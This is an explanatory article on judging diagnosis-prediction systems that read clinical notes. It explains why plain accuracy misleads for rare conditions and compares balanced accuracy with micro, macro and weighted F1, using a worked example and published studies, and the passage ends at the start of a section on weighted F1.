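# Judging systems that predict diagnoses from clinical notes: accuracy, per-class error rates and weighted F1

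## How systems predict diagnoses from clinical notes and how their errors are counted

Clinical notes are the written part of a patient's medical record. They describe why the patient came, what the doctor found, what the tests showed and what the staff did. In automated diagnosis prediction, software reads those notes and predicts which diseases the patient has. Hospital patients usually have several at once, such as high blood pressure and diabetes as well as the condition that brought them in, so the software has to return a set of diagnoses, which researchers call multi-label prediction. For each note, the system in effect makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every diagnosis on a list.

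The list of possible diagnoses usually comes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue of codes that the World Health Organization maintains and that hospitals use for billing and statistics. The ninth revision has more than 14,000 codes and the tenth has more than 68,000 (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding*). Many of these codes have almost no examples to learn from, so researchers often cut each code to its first three characters. This merges "malignant hypertensive renal disease" (403.0) into "hypertensive renal disease" (403), for example, and leaves between 1,000 and 1,600 codes.

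A few codes are very common and most are rare. Much of the research in this field uses MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, or its successor, MIMIC-IV. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) found that the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III made up only about a third of all the codes assigned, and that no hospital stay had all of its codes among those 50.

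A system that checks a thousand notes against a thousand codes makes a million decisions. Most of the disagreement about how to judge these systems is about how to summarize those decisions.

### What the notes contain and what the prediction is for

The most established use of these systems is coding finished hospital stays. In the United States, according to Gan and colleagues, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary when the patient leaves. A clinical coder then reads the record and assigns ICD codes, which place the stay in a payment group with a set rate. In automated coding, software assigns the codes. The discharge summaries used for testing in *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes* (Baumel, Nassour-Kassis and colleagues, 2017) averaged about 1,900 words. By the time a stay is coded, the doctors have usually reached their diagnoses and written them down, so the task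 is closer to finding diagnoses in the text than to making them. A missed code can affect more than billing. Ji and colleagues point out that a diagnosis code can trigger an automated care pathway, and that hospitals rely on codes to check whether patients with a given illness got the right treatment.

Predicting diagnoses at admission is a different task, because the system can use only what the staff knew when the patient arrived. Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, set up the version that later studies follow. Public collections hold few real admission notes, so they created substitutes from MIMIC-III discharge summaries by keeping only the sections known on arrival, such as the chief complaint, the history of the present illness, past illnesses, medications, allergies and the physical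 examination. This gave 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. From each note, the system has to predict the codes that the hospital recorded for the whole stay. Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN-DDx*, call this harder than coding a finished summary and closer to real decision support, which seems right, since a prediction made after discharge is of little use to a doctor.

The two jobs overlap, though. Van Aken and colleagues found that the admission text already mentioned most of the coded diseases. Many were chronic conditions like diabetes, and the emergency ward had already identified others. They scored their model on how well it ranked notes with a diagnosis above notes without it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It reached 87.1 for diagnoses the note mentioned and 82.4 for those it did not. So the model did infer some diagnoses, but any overall score on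 this task mixes inference with copying.

Some studies of early diagnosis don't use codes. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, a model that is now two years old, on the records of 79 real emergency patients at triage, at the first meeting with a physician and at admission. The model wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the patient's state. Two physicians graded each list without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. At triage, the model's list included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases and reports 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to the clinical reference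 service epocrates. These figures are impressive, but they measure something narrower than multi-label scoring does. Each patient has one target diagnosis, and a list that includes it counts as correct no matter how many wrong diagnoses it also includes.

The remaining use is alerting, in which software checks for one condition as new information comes in and interrupts somebody when it predicts that a patient has it. *Outcomes and cost effectiveness of an EHR embedded AI screener*, by Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, studied a neural network that reads hospital notes in real time for signs of opioid use disorder and recommends a consultation with addiction specialists. The alert appears when a clinician opens the patient's chart, and the clinician can dismiss it, according to *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* from the UW School of Medicine and Public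 Health.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in two San Diego emergency departments. An ordinary statistical model first computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. The alarm goes off if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where the model is unsure, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses by likelihood. The alarm then goes off only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds reason to suspect a bacterial infection.

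Mistakes do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A coder can delete a wrong suggestion in seconds, but a false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient, and a missed alarm may lead to a death.

### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier uses the note to assign a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list, then flags every diagnosis whose probability is at or above a decision threshold. One of the models that Baumel and colleagues tested used a threshold of 0.5 for every code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, instead chose the single threshold that scored best on a separate set of notes. Each diagnosis can also have its own threshold. Changing a threshold changes which diagnoses the classifier flags, so an error rate applies only to the threshold setting at which it was measured.

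A generative language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes out a list of diagnoses. The usual setup has no threshold, and any diagnosis the model leaves off the list counts as a "no". Another program has to turn the text into codes before it can be scored. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model writes the codes themselves, and a parser merges duplicates and discards invalid codes. In *CliniBench*, Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2025) asked for exactly 20 short descriptions in plain words and matched each to an ICD code by similarity of meaning.

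This conversion step can change the error count, and it tends to get less scrutiny than it should. Grundmann and colleagues found that models filled their 20 places with near-repeats such as "Lung Cancer", "Lung Carcinoma" and "Cancer", which shrink to fewer codes once duplicates are removed. Frick and colleagues discarded any predicted code that did not occur among the correct answers of the test set, so these wrong codes did not count as errors. When they did count them, macro-F1 (an average over all the codes, here on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by up to 3.1 points. That is a large change on a test where one of their better models scored 18.2, though it did not reverse their main comparison, between models trained with and without written-out reasoning.

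Whether classifiers or generative models do better has changed quickly. Grundmann and colleagues found that classifiers trained on hospital records mostly beat a dozen open language models that had no such training. Wang and colleagues then trained generative models on the coding task itself, and these matched or passed the best classifier on the 50 most common codes and came close to it on the full list. Frick and colleagues report that on admission notes, even their smallest trained generative model reached a macro-F1 of 10.4, compared with 8.2 for the strongest classifier. The language models in the earlier study seem to have done worse mostly because they lacked training.

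The families also overlap. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a language model that learns from notes to give well-calibrated probabilities of what will happen to a patient. A threshold can be applied to these probabilities, as to any others. The San Diego sepsis alarm uses both kinds of system in one pipeline.

### Right and wrong, one diagnosis at a time

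Whatever the system, the counting starts the same way. Take a single diagnosis and go through the test notes one by one. For each note there is a reference label, which is the record of whether the patient had the diagnosis, and there is the system's decision. Four things can happen:

- **True positive (TP):** the patient has the diagnosis and the system flags it.
- **False negative (FN):** the patient has the diagnosis and the system fails to flag it. This is a missed diagnosis.
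- **False positive (FP):** the patient does not have the diagnosis and the system flags it anyway.
- **True negative (TN):** the patient does not have the diagnosis and the system does not flag it.

"True" and "false" mean only that a prediction matches or doesn't match the reference label, which can be wrong or too narrow. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the sepsis alarm's false positives and agreed that there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31 of those patients when the alarm sounded.

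Five rates follow from the four counts:

- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN). Of the notes with the diagnosis, the share that the system flags. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- **False-negative rate** = FN / (TP + FN), or 1 minus recall. Of the notes with the diagnosis, the share that the system misses.
- **Specificity** = TN / (TN + FP). Of the notes without the diagnosis, the share that the system correctly leaves alone.
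- **False-positive rate** = FP / (TN + FP), or 1 minus specificity. Of the notes without the diagnosis, the share that the system flags.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP). Of the notes that the system flags, the share that really have the diagnosis. Doctors call it positive predictive value.

People often get the denominators of these measures wrong. Recall and the false-negative rate are fractions of the patients who have the disease, and the number of these patients in the test set is the diagnosis's support. Specificity and the false-positive rate are fractions of the patients who do not have it. Precision is a fraction of all the patients the system flags, whether or not they have the disease.

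A denominator can also be zero. If the system never flags a diagnosis, precision for that diagnosis is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Recall is undefined if no test note carries the diagnosis. This happens often with long lists of codes. Van Aken and colleagues have 1,266 diagnosis codes in their data, of which 1,031 appear in the test notes. Frick and colleagues compute their average from 830 of 1,157 codes. Grundmann and colleagues leave out any code that is absent from their training, validation or test data. These choices are sensible, but they exclude some of the rarest diagnoses before scoring begins.

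### A worked example: 1,000 notes and four diagnoses

Suppose two systems, A and B, read the same 1,000 notes and decide which of four diagnoses are present in each. Hypertension (high blood pressure) is present in 500 notes, diabetes in 200, heart failure in 90, and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill quickly) in 10. The two systems' decisions differ only on pulmonary embolism.

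| Diagnosis | System | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | False-negative rate | Specificity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | A and B | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Diabetes | A and B | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Heart failure | A and B | 63 | 27 | 27 | 883 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 70.0% |
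| Pulmonary embolism | A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 989 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Pulmonary embolism | B | 9 | 1 | 40 | 950 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 18.4% |

In the heart failure row, for example, 90 patients have the condition and the systems find 63 of them, so recall is 63/90, or 70%. They miss the other 27, a false-negative rate of 30%. They also flag 27 of the 910 patients without heart failure, a false-positive rate of about 3%. Of the 90 patients they flag, 63 have the condition, so precision is also 70%. Recall and precision are equal here only because the example has as many false positives as false negatives, which is rare in real systems.

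System A flags pulmonary embolism in two of 1,000 notes. One of those flags is correct, and the system misses nine of the ten patients who have the condition. System B flags 49 notes and misses one patient. It finds eight more cases than System A but also raises 39 more false flags.

### The false-positive rate is not the share of flags that are wrong

System B's false-positive rate for pulmonary embolism is 4.0%. This is different from the share of its pulmonary embolism flags that are mistaken, which is 81.6% (40 of 49).

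Both figures are correct, and both count the same 40 false positives. The false-positive rate is those 40 divided by the 990 patients without a clot, while the share of wrong flags is those 40 divided by the 49 flags. The share of wrong flags, also called the false discovery rate, equals 1 minus precision. The two figures can differ widely when a disease is rare, because even a small fraction of the many healthy patients can outnumber all the patients who are ill. For hypertension, which half the patients have, both figures happen to be 10%, so someone who learned the terms from common diseases might never notice the difference.

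The difference between the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong matters in practice. A nurse who answers System B's alerts for pulmonary embolism would find about four in five of them wrong and might soon stop answering, even though the false-positive rate is only 4%. But the share of wrong flags alone doesn't show how many patients without the condition the system flags.

The sepsis alarm is an example of this with real patients. In the test on past records, Shashikumar and colleagues report a sensitivity of 72.1% and a precision of 52.9%, so about 47% of the alarms were wrong. They do not give a false-positive rate with these figures, but about one emergency visit in six involved sepsis, so if each visit counts once, we can estimate the rate at about 13%. They also report 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour, or roughly one every six hours in a 20-bed unit. These figures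 all describe the same false alarms, so the system can look better or worse depending on which one is quoted. The published comparison with a version that lacked the language model is more useful than any single figure. That version caught nearly the same share of sepsis cases (72.9%), but more than three-quarters of its alarms were wrong.

### Two senses of "accuracy"

Doctors and computer scientists mean different things by "accuracy". In medicine, "diagnostic accuracy" covers several measures of how well a test agrees with a reference standard, including sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values. A study of diagnostic accuracy normally reports at least two of these, because a test can be good at identifying people who have a disease but poor at identifying people who don't.

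In machine learning, accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. For a single diagnosis, that is the number of true positives and true negatives (TP + TN) divided by the total number of notes. When each note can have several diagnoses, accuracy can be measured in two ways. Per-decision accuracy is the share of yes-or-no decisions that are right, across every note and every diagnosis. Exact-match accuracy is the share of notes for which the whole set of diagnoses is right, so a single error makes the note count as wrong.

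Studies of clinical coding define accuracy in other ways. Gan and colleagues define "code accuracy" as the number of codes in both the predicted and the correct set, divided by the number in either set. They also cite a British review of 32 studies in which human coders had a median accuracy of 83.2%, with results from 50% to 98%. Some of those studies checked only the first three digits of each code and most checked four, so differing definitions may explain part of that range.

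*CliniBench* also uses "main diagnosis accuracy", which measures how often the first diagnosis on a patient's record appears anywhere among the system's 20 predictions. The best classifier reached 80.9% on the hospital-wide records. For the same 20 predictions, its recall averaged over the codes was 30.5% and its precision 22.7%. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would probably think the system was much better than it is.

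## The case for one accuracy figure, and why it misleads

Most people ask for accuracy first, and it has advantages. A hospital manager can understand "right 94% of the time" without learning what a false-positive rate is. If the test notes resemble the notes the system will read in use, accuracy also estimates the chance that a prediction is right. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, call it "simple and intuitive" but warn against relying on it.

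Accuracy works best when each case has exactly one right answer, the possible answers are about equally common, and every mistake does about the same harm. A single figure then leaves out little. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for a different measure in most settings, but they consider accuracy suitable for head-to-head comparisons of two answers, where the labels are balanced.

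Multiple-choice medical exams come close to these conditions, and researchers have used them often. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. The most common task, in 44.5% of the studies, was answering questions that test medical knowledge, such as those in licensing exams. Only one study had a model assign billing codes, and only 5% used data from real patient care. Accuracy was the main thing measured in 95.4% of the studies, but the review counts several measures as accuracy, so this doesn't mean that nearly every study reported a single percentage. A later review of 187 studies, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found that 94.1% measured accuracy and 24.1% used real patient data.

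Clinical notes meet none of the conditions that make accuracy safe. One patient can have a dozen diagnoses, most diagnoses are rare, and missing a blood clot in the lung is much worse than missing acid reflux.

### Three figures called accuracy

When a note has several diagnoses, it isn't obvious what a "right" prediction is. Researchers use the word "accuracy" for at least three figures.

Exact-match accuracy scores whole notes, while per-decision accuracy scores single yes-or-no decisions. Many papers report the complement of per-decision accuracy, called Hamming loss, which is the share of decisions that are wrong. A third measure, Jaccard or overlap accuracy, uses the formula that Gan and colleagues call "code accuracy". If Y is a note's recorded set of diagnoses and Z is the predicted set, the note scores |Y ∩ Z| / |Y ∪ Z|, the shared diagnoses as a fraction of all those in either set.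 Jaccard accuracy is the average of these scores over all notes.

Suppose a patient has hypertension, diabetes and heart failure, and the system flags only the first two. The table shows how this prediction scores, first with a list of four possible diagnoses and then with a list of 1,157.

| Figure | Four possible diagnoses | 1,157 possible diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Jaccard (overlap) | 2/3 = 66.7% | 2/3 = 66.7% |
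| Per-decision | 3/4 = 75.0% | 1,156/1,157 = 99.9% |

The prediction is the same in both columns. The longer list only adds 1,153 diagnoses that the patient doesn't have and the system didn't flag, and each counts as correct in per-decision accuracy.

The gaps are just as wide in published results. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a per-decision accuracy of about 96.6% for a model whose exact-match accuracy was about 31%. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) points out that two datasets with similar Hamming loss can have overlap accuracies of about 30% and above 70%.

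Papers differ in which of the three figures they call "accuracy". *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* (2017) uses the term for the overlap figure, which *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (2015) traces to a 2004 paper by Godbole and Sarawagi. *Student Performance Prediction with Optimum Multilabel Ensemble Model* (2019) uses it for exact match but notes that others use it for overlap.

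Sometimes the formula a paper prints does not match the accuracy it reports. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (Huang, Osorio and Sy, 2018) defines accuracy with the overlap formula. But for one model on the 50 most common codes, it reports an accuracy of 0.9354 and a Hamming loss of 0.0645, which add up to almost exactly 1. The same is true of two other models, so the accuracy figures must be per-decision. A reader who trusted the formula would think that the predicted and correct codes overlapped by 94%, when the model's recall was only 28%.

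### What "no" to everything scores

In the example of 1,000 notes and four diagnoses, System A gets 3,756 of its 4,000 decisions right, a per-decision accuracy of 93.9%. This is less impressive than it sounds. Most patients don't have most of the diagnoses, so a program that answered "no" every time without reading the notes would get 3,200 right, or 80.0%. Any per-decision accuracy should be reported with this "always no" baseline.

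For pulmonary embolism alone, System A is no more accurate than the baseline, which always answers "no". Both score 99.0%, because System A finds one of the ten clots but also raises one false flag, and these cancel out. System B misses only one of the ten clots but raises 40 false flags, so it scores 95.9%, about three points below the baseline. Over all four diagnoses, System A still leads by 93.9% to 93.1%, so someone who chose by accuracy would buy the system that misses nine clots out of ten. That could conceivably be the right choice if false flags did enough harm, but accuracy doesn't measure that harm.

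The reason is a simple identity that Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give in *Performance metrics in machine learning*:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Pulmonary embolism has a prevalence of 1% in the example, so recall makes up 1% of the weight in accuracy and specificity 99%. Finding every clot instead of none can raise accuracy by only one percentage point, and wrongly flagging about 1% of the other patients cancels that gain. Baygin and colleagues show the same effect with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 has an accuracy of 94.9%, while labelling every case negative gives 99.0%. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, warn clinicians that, in screening for rare conditions, such a rule can score high and have no clinical value.

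Longer lists of codes make this worse. In the admission data of Frick and colleagues, the median patient has 12 of 1,157 possible codes. A system that predicts no codes for such a patient gets 1,145 decisions right, or 99.0%. A system that finds all 12 correct codes but adds 12 wrong ones gets the same score. A perfect system scores 100%, only one percentage point more than a system that finds nothing. If the patient had 12 of the roughly 68,000 codes in the full tenth revision, predicting nothing would score 99.98%.

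The results of Huang and colleagues on real discharge summaries fit this pattern. They trained several models to predict the 10 most common codes in MIMIC-III, and then the 50 most common. The model that was strongest on 10 codes had an accuracy of 89.7% there and 93.5% on 50 codes, even though its recall, the share of diagnoses it found, fell from 65% to 28%. Accuracy also misranked the simpler models on the 50 codes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 9.5%, while logistic regression had an accuracy of 91.5% and a recall of 32.1%. The random forest had somewhat higher precision, but it missed about nine in ten of the diagnoses it should have found. Huang and colleagues noted that a classifier that always answers "no" would have an accuracy close to 1.

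Researchers kept reporting accuracy anyway. In the abstract of *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes*, Singh, Guntu and colleagues (2020) report an "overall accuracy" of 93.76% for 50 codes, though they concede in the paper that accuracy alone isn't enough when some labels are much more common than others. In their comparison table, a model from Huang and colleagues has nearly the same accuracy, 93.54%, but its recall is 27.8%, while theirs is 93.5%. The studies used different data (Singh and colleagues included procedure codes, for instance), so the recalls don't prove that one model is better, but a reader who saw only the accuracies wouldn't know that the recalls differed.

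### Exact match fails the other way

Exact-match accuracy prevents a system from scoring well by saying "no" to patients who are ill, but it is far too harsh. Suppose a patient has 12 recorded codes. A system that finds 11 of them and misses only acid reflux gets zero for that note, the same as a system that returns 12 wrong codes. *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr* calls this kind of scoring "rather drastic", and *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) also objects that it penalizes partly correct and totally wrong answers equally.

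The measure also gets harsher as the list gets longer. If a system gets each of 1,157 decisions right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent of each other, it gets all of them right on only about 31% of notes (0.999 to the power of 1,157). Errors in real notes are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but the example shows how a good system can get a very low score.

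Readers also can't work out exact-match accuracy from the error counts for each diagnosis, so they can know it only if the study reports it. System A makes 100 errors on hypertension, 80 on diabetes, 54 on heart failure and 10 on pulmonary embolism. If each of these 244 errors falls on a different note, 244 notes are wrong and exact-match accuracy is 75.6%. If the errors overlap as much as possible, only 100 notes are wrong and exact-match accuracy is 90.0%. System B's exact-match accuracy could likewise be anywhere from 72.5% to 90.0%, so either system could be ahead.

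All-or-nothing scoring is right for some jobs. A billing department might want to know what share of hospital stays it could code with no human correction, and exact match measures that. One omission can also spoil an otherwise good consultation. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests language models on simulated patients, passes a model on a case only if it reaches the correct diagnosis, completes the clinical actions and asks every question that clinicians marked as essential. Among the 31 models tested, the highest diagnostic accuracy was 90.7%, but the highest score under this strict rule was 29.4%. The benchmark also scores each component separately, which matters because the strict score doesn't show what went wrong.

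Overlap accuracy avoids both extremes. It gives partial credit and ignores diagnoses that nobody recorded or flagged, so a system that always answers "no" scores zero on any note with a diagnosis. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* favors it over the other two for most standard problems. That seems reasonable for describing how well a system handles a typical note, but overlap accuracy treats every code alike. If a patient has 12 codes and the system finds all but the pulmonary embolism, the note scores 11/12, or 91.7%, the same as if the missing code were acid reflux. Only ten notes in 1,000 involve a clot, so a system could miss every clot and barely lower its average.

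### Whether balanced accuracy repairs the figure

A better way to defend a single number is to change how accuracy weights patients with and without the disease. Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, so patients with the disease count for half of the score however few they are. For pulmonary embolism, "always no" gets 50%, System A about 55% and System B 93%. The ranking is now sensible, at least if missing a clot is worse than a few dozen false flags.

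Collot and colleagues make the fullest case for it. Their subject is automated judges, programs that decide whether a language model's answer has some property, such as breaking a safety rule. They want to use the judges' verdicts to compare how often different models break the rule. If the true share of violations is x, a judge will report

y = recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

If two models' true shares differ by Δx, the difference measured with the judge is (recall − false-positive rate) × Δx. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing, and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2. So the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences the least. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best available judge in 75.2% of 100,000 simulated scenarios, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

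This is a good argument for the job it addresses, and the algebra should carry over to clinical notes if the job is to compare how common a disease is in two hospitals, provided that the system's error rates are the same in both. The argument doesn't extend to finding individual patients, because balanced accuracy leaves out precision, the share of flags that are correct. The screening model of Baygin and colleagues has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, but only 13.9% of its flags are correct. In another of their examples, recall stays at 80% and specificity at 90% as the disease becomes rarer, so balanced accuracy stays at 85%. Precision falls from 88.9% when half the patients are ill to 0.8% when one in a thousand is.

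Equal weighting is also a strong assumption about harm. A system that finds half of the ten clots and raises no false flags has a balanced accuracy of 75%. So does a system that finds all ten but also flags 495 of the 990 healthy patients, yet no doctor would regard the two as interchangeable. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write that recall and specificity are "almost never" equally important in medicine, though they also object to plain accuracy at most clinical thresholds. They add that choosing the decision threshold to maximize Youden's J implies that the best threshold is the prevalence of the disease. For pulmonary embolism in the example, that would be 1%, which means accepting up to 99 false positives for each clot found. For hypertension it would be 50%, or one false positive per true positive.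 Perhaps a clot does justify 99 false alarms, but that number is based only on how rare clots are and takes no account of how dangerous they are.

When a system predicts many diagnoses, each has its own balanced accuracy, and these have to be combined. Averaging recall alone, as balanced accuracy does when each case has a single label, would be a mistake here because a system that flagged every diagnosis for every patient would score 100%. A plain average of balanced accuracy over the four diagnoses gives System A 79.0% and System B 88.5%, so the failure on pulmonary embolism is visible. But on a list of 1,157 codes, a system that went from System B's performance on pulmonary embolism to missing every case would lose only about 0.04 of a percentage point from its average.

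## The case for averaged F1 scores: micro, macro and weighted

Researchers in clinical language processing usually deal with the flaws of accuracy by leaving true negatives out of the score. For a single diagnosis, their standard measure is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trace it to ecology, where Dice and Sørensen introduced it independently in the 1940s. Van Rijsbergen rediscovered it in the 1970s, and it later spread from document search to machine learning. It suits document search because someone searching a library wants the relevant documents without too many irrelevant ones, and doesn't care how many irrelevant documents the search correctly left out.

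The same reasoning applies to a list of 1,157 codes. A patient has very few of them, and a system deserves little credit for not flagging the rest. Because F1 excludes true negatives, a program that always answers "no" scores 0, even though its per-decision accuracy could be 99%.

It is also hard to get a high F1 by avoiding only one kind of error. A system that flagged pulmonary embolism in all 1,000 patients of the running example would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. The ordinary average of the two is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2% because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure.

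The third attraction of F1 is that it combines precision and recall into one number that can be used to rank systems. Competition organizers have to choose a winner, and a developer with twenty versions of a model has to choose one. Comparing precision and recall separately often leaves the choice unclear, because one version has higher precision and another has higher recall.

### Three ways to average over diagnoses

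Each diagnosis has its own F1, so judging a system with a long list of diagnoses requires combining the scores. There are three common ways to do this. In the formulas, C is the number of diagnoses and s is the support of each.

- **Micro F1** adds up the counts for all diagnoses first: 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN).
- **Macro F1** is the plain average of the per-diagnosis scores: ΣF1 / C.
- **Weighted F1** averages the same scores in proportion to support: Σ(s × F1) / Σs.

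For System A, the pooled counts are 674 true positives, 118 false positives and 126 false negatives, so micro F1 is 1,348/1,592, or 0.847. Macro F1 is (0.900 + 0.800 + 0.700 + 0.167)/4, or 0.642. Weighted F1 is (500 × 0.900 + 200 × 0.800 + 90 × 0.700 + 10 × 0.167)/800, or 0.843.

| F1 score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Diabetes | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Heart failure | 0.700 | 0.700 |
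| Pulmonary embolism | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| **Micro** | 0.847 | 0.832 |
| **Macro** | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| **Weighted** | 0.843 | 0.845 |

System B misses one clot where System A misses nine. Micro F1 nevertheless falls, weighted F1 barely moves, and only macro F1 clearly rises.

Micro F1 falls because extra flags raise an F1 score only if the share of them that are correct is more than half the current score. System B flags pulmonary embolism 47 more times than System A, and eight of those extra flags (17%) are correct. System A's F1 for pulmonary embolism alone is 0.167, so the extra flags raise it if more than 8% are correct, which they are. Its pooled score is 0.847, so more than 42% would have to be correct. The better a system is at finding hypertension, the more often its extra pulmonary embolism flags must be correct to raise micro F1, and it's hard to think of a clinical reason for that.

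Macro F1 gets the order right here, but not very securely. Suppose System A found one more clot and changed nothing else. It would still miss eight of the ten, yet its F1 for pulmonary embolism would jump to 0.308 and its macro F1 to 0.677, a hair above System B's. Two things cause this. With only ten cases, each one moves the score a lot. And F1 counts a missed clot and a false flag as equally bad, so System B's 40 false flags nearly cancel its success in finding nine clots. (A variant called F-beta changes that exchange rate.)

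### How two competitions chose their averages

The field has been split over which average to use since its first public competitions. In 2007, teams assigned 45 ICD codes to 976 reports on children's chest X-rays and kidney procedures. Pestian, Brew and colleagues (2007), in *A Shared Task Involving Multi-label Classification of Clinical Free Text*, ranked the teams by micro F1 because they cared more about how many patients' cases were correctly documented and billed than about covering the full range of codes. That is a sensible argument for billing, since each code on each record is a piece of work and common codes make up most of it.

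A single number makes it easy to rank systems, even when the ranking means little. The best system scored 0.891, but the organizers found no statistically significant differences among the about 35 systems that scored 0.70 or higher.

Pestian and colleagues also calculated a score based on financial penalties. A hospital that omits a code loses the revenue from it, but under the rules they describe, one that adds a wrong code pays back three times what it earned. They therefore counted a wrong code as three times as bad as a missing one. This swapped the systems in second and third place, because the third-place system had assigned fewer codes (1,167 against 1,232).

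The organizers also scored the human coders. Three teams had coded each report, one from the hospital and two from outside companies, and the reference codes were those that at least two teams had assigned. The hospital's coders came last on micro F1 (0.826) and macro F1 (0.612, while both companies scored above 0.88). They came first on the cost-based score (0.906). The organizers suspected that on rare codes the two companies often agreed with each other and outvoted the hospital. If so, the hospital's low macro F1 is partly a result of how the organizers built the reference.

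The 2008 competition, run by the medical informatics project i2b2, instead made macro F1 the primary measure and micro F1 the secondary one because some classes had far fewer records than others. Teams read discharge summaries and judged whether each patient had obesity and 15 related conditions. According to *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009), 30 teams submitted 136 sets of predictions, and the competition emphasized the rare classes.

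For each disease, a system had to choose one of four judgments (present, absent, questionable or unmentioned), and these judgments, not the diseases, were the "classes". *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) reports that, in the part of the task that relied on explicit statements in the text, the test set had 5,770 "unmentioned" judgments, 2,192 "present", 65 "absent" and 17 "questionable". The overall macro F1 averaged over these four judgments, so the 17 questionable cases, about 0.2% of the total, determined a quarter of the score.

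Savova, Clark and colleagues, in *The Mayo/MITRE System for Discovery of Obesity and Its Comorbidities*, report a micro F1 of 0.967 and a macro F1 of 0.738 for their best entry on this part. Its F1 was 0.98 for "unmentioned" and 0.95 for "present", but 0.61 for "absent" and 0.41 for "questionable". The gap between micro and macro F1 therefore reflects the system's difficulty in recognizing when a doctor described a disease as questionable or absent, and does not show whether the system missed rare diseases.

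Scores for single diseases were even more fragile. For acid reflux disease, the test set had only one questionable case, and Yao and colleagues report a micro F1 of 0.988 but a macro F1 of 0.488 for a leading system. They attribute such gaps to the small number of questionable and absent records.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes reporting both micro and macro F1 as standard in multi-label research and shows why one isn't enough. On a set of Reuters news articles, one version of its method always predicted the most common topic and scored 41.6 out of 100 on micro F1 and 10.9 on macro F1. A second version, which checked each topic separately, raised macro F1 to 38.2 and left micro F1 almost unchanged.

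Macro F1 can be higher than micro F1. Liu and colleagues found a micro F1 of 0.892 and a macro F1 of 0.843 on data about forest types, but on data about dried bean varieties, macro F1 was slightly higher than micro F1 because the classifier did well on the smaller classes.

Many organizers give no good reason for their choice of measure. For *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) read the overview papers of 42 recent language-processing competitions. Only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their measure, and 73.8% gave none or used only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". The 2007 organizers justified their choice better than most.

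### What weighted F1 adds

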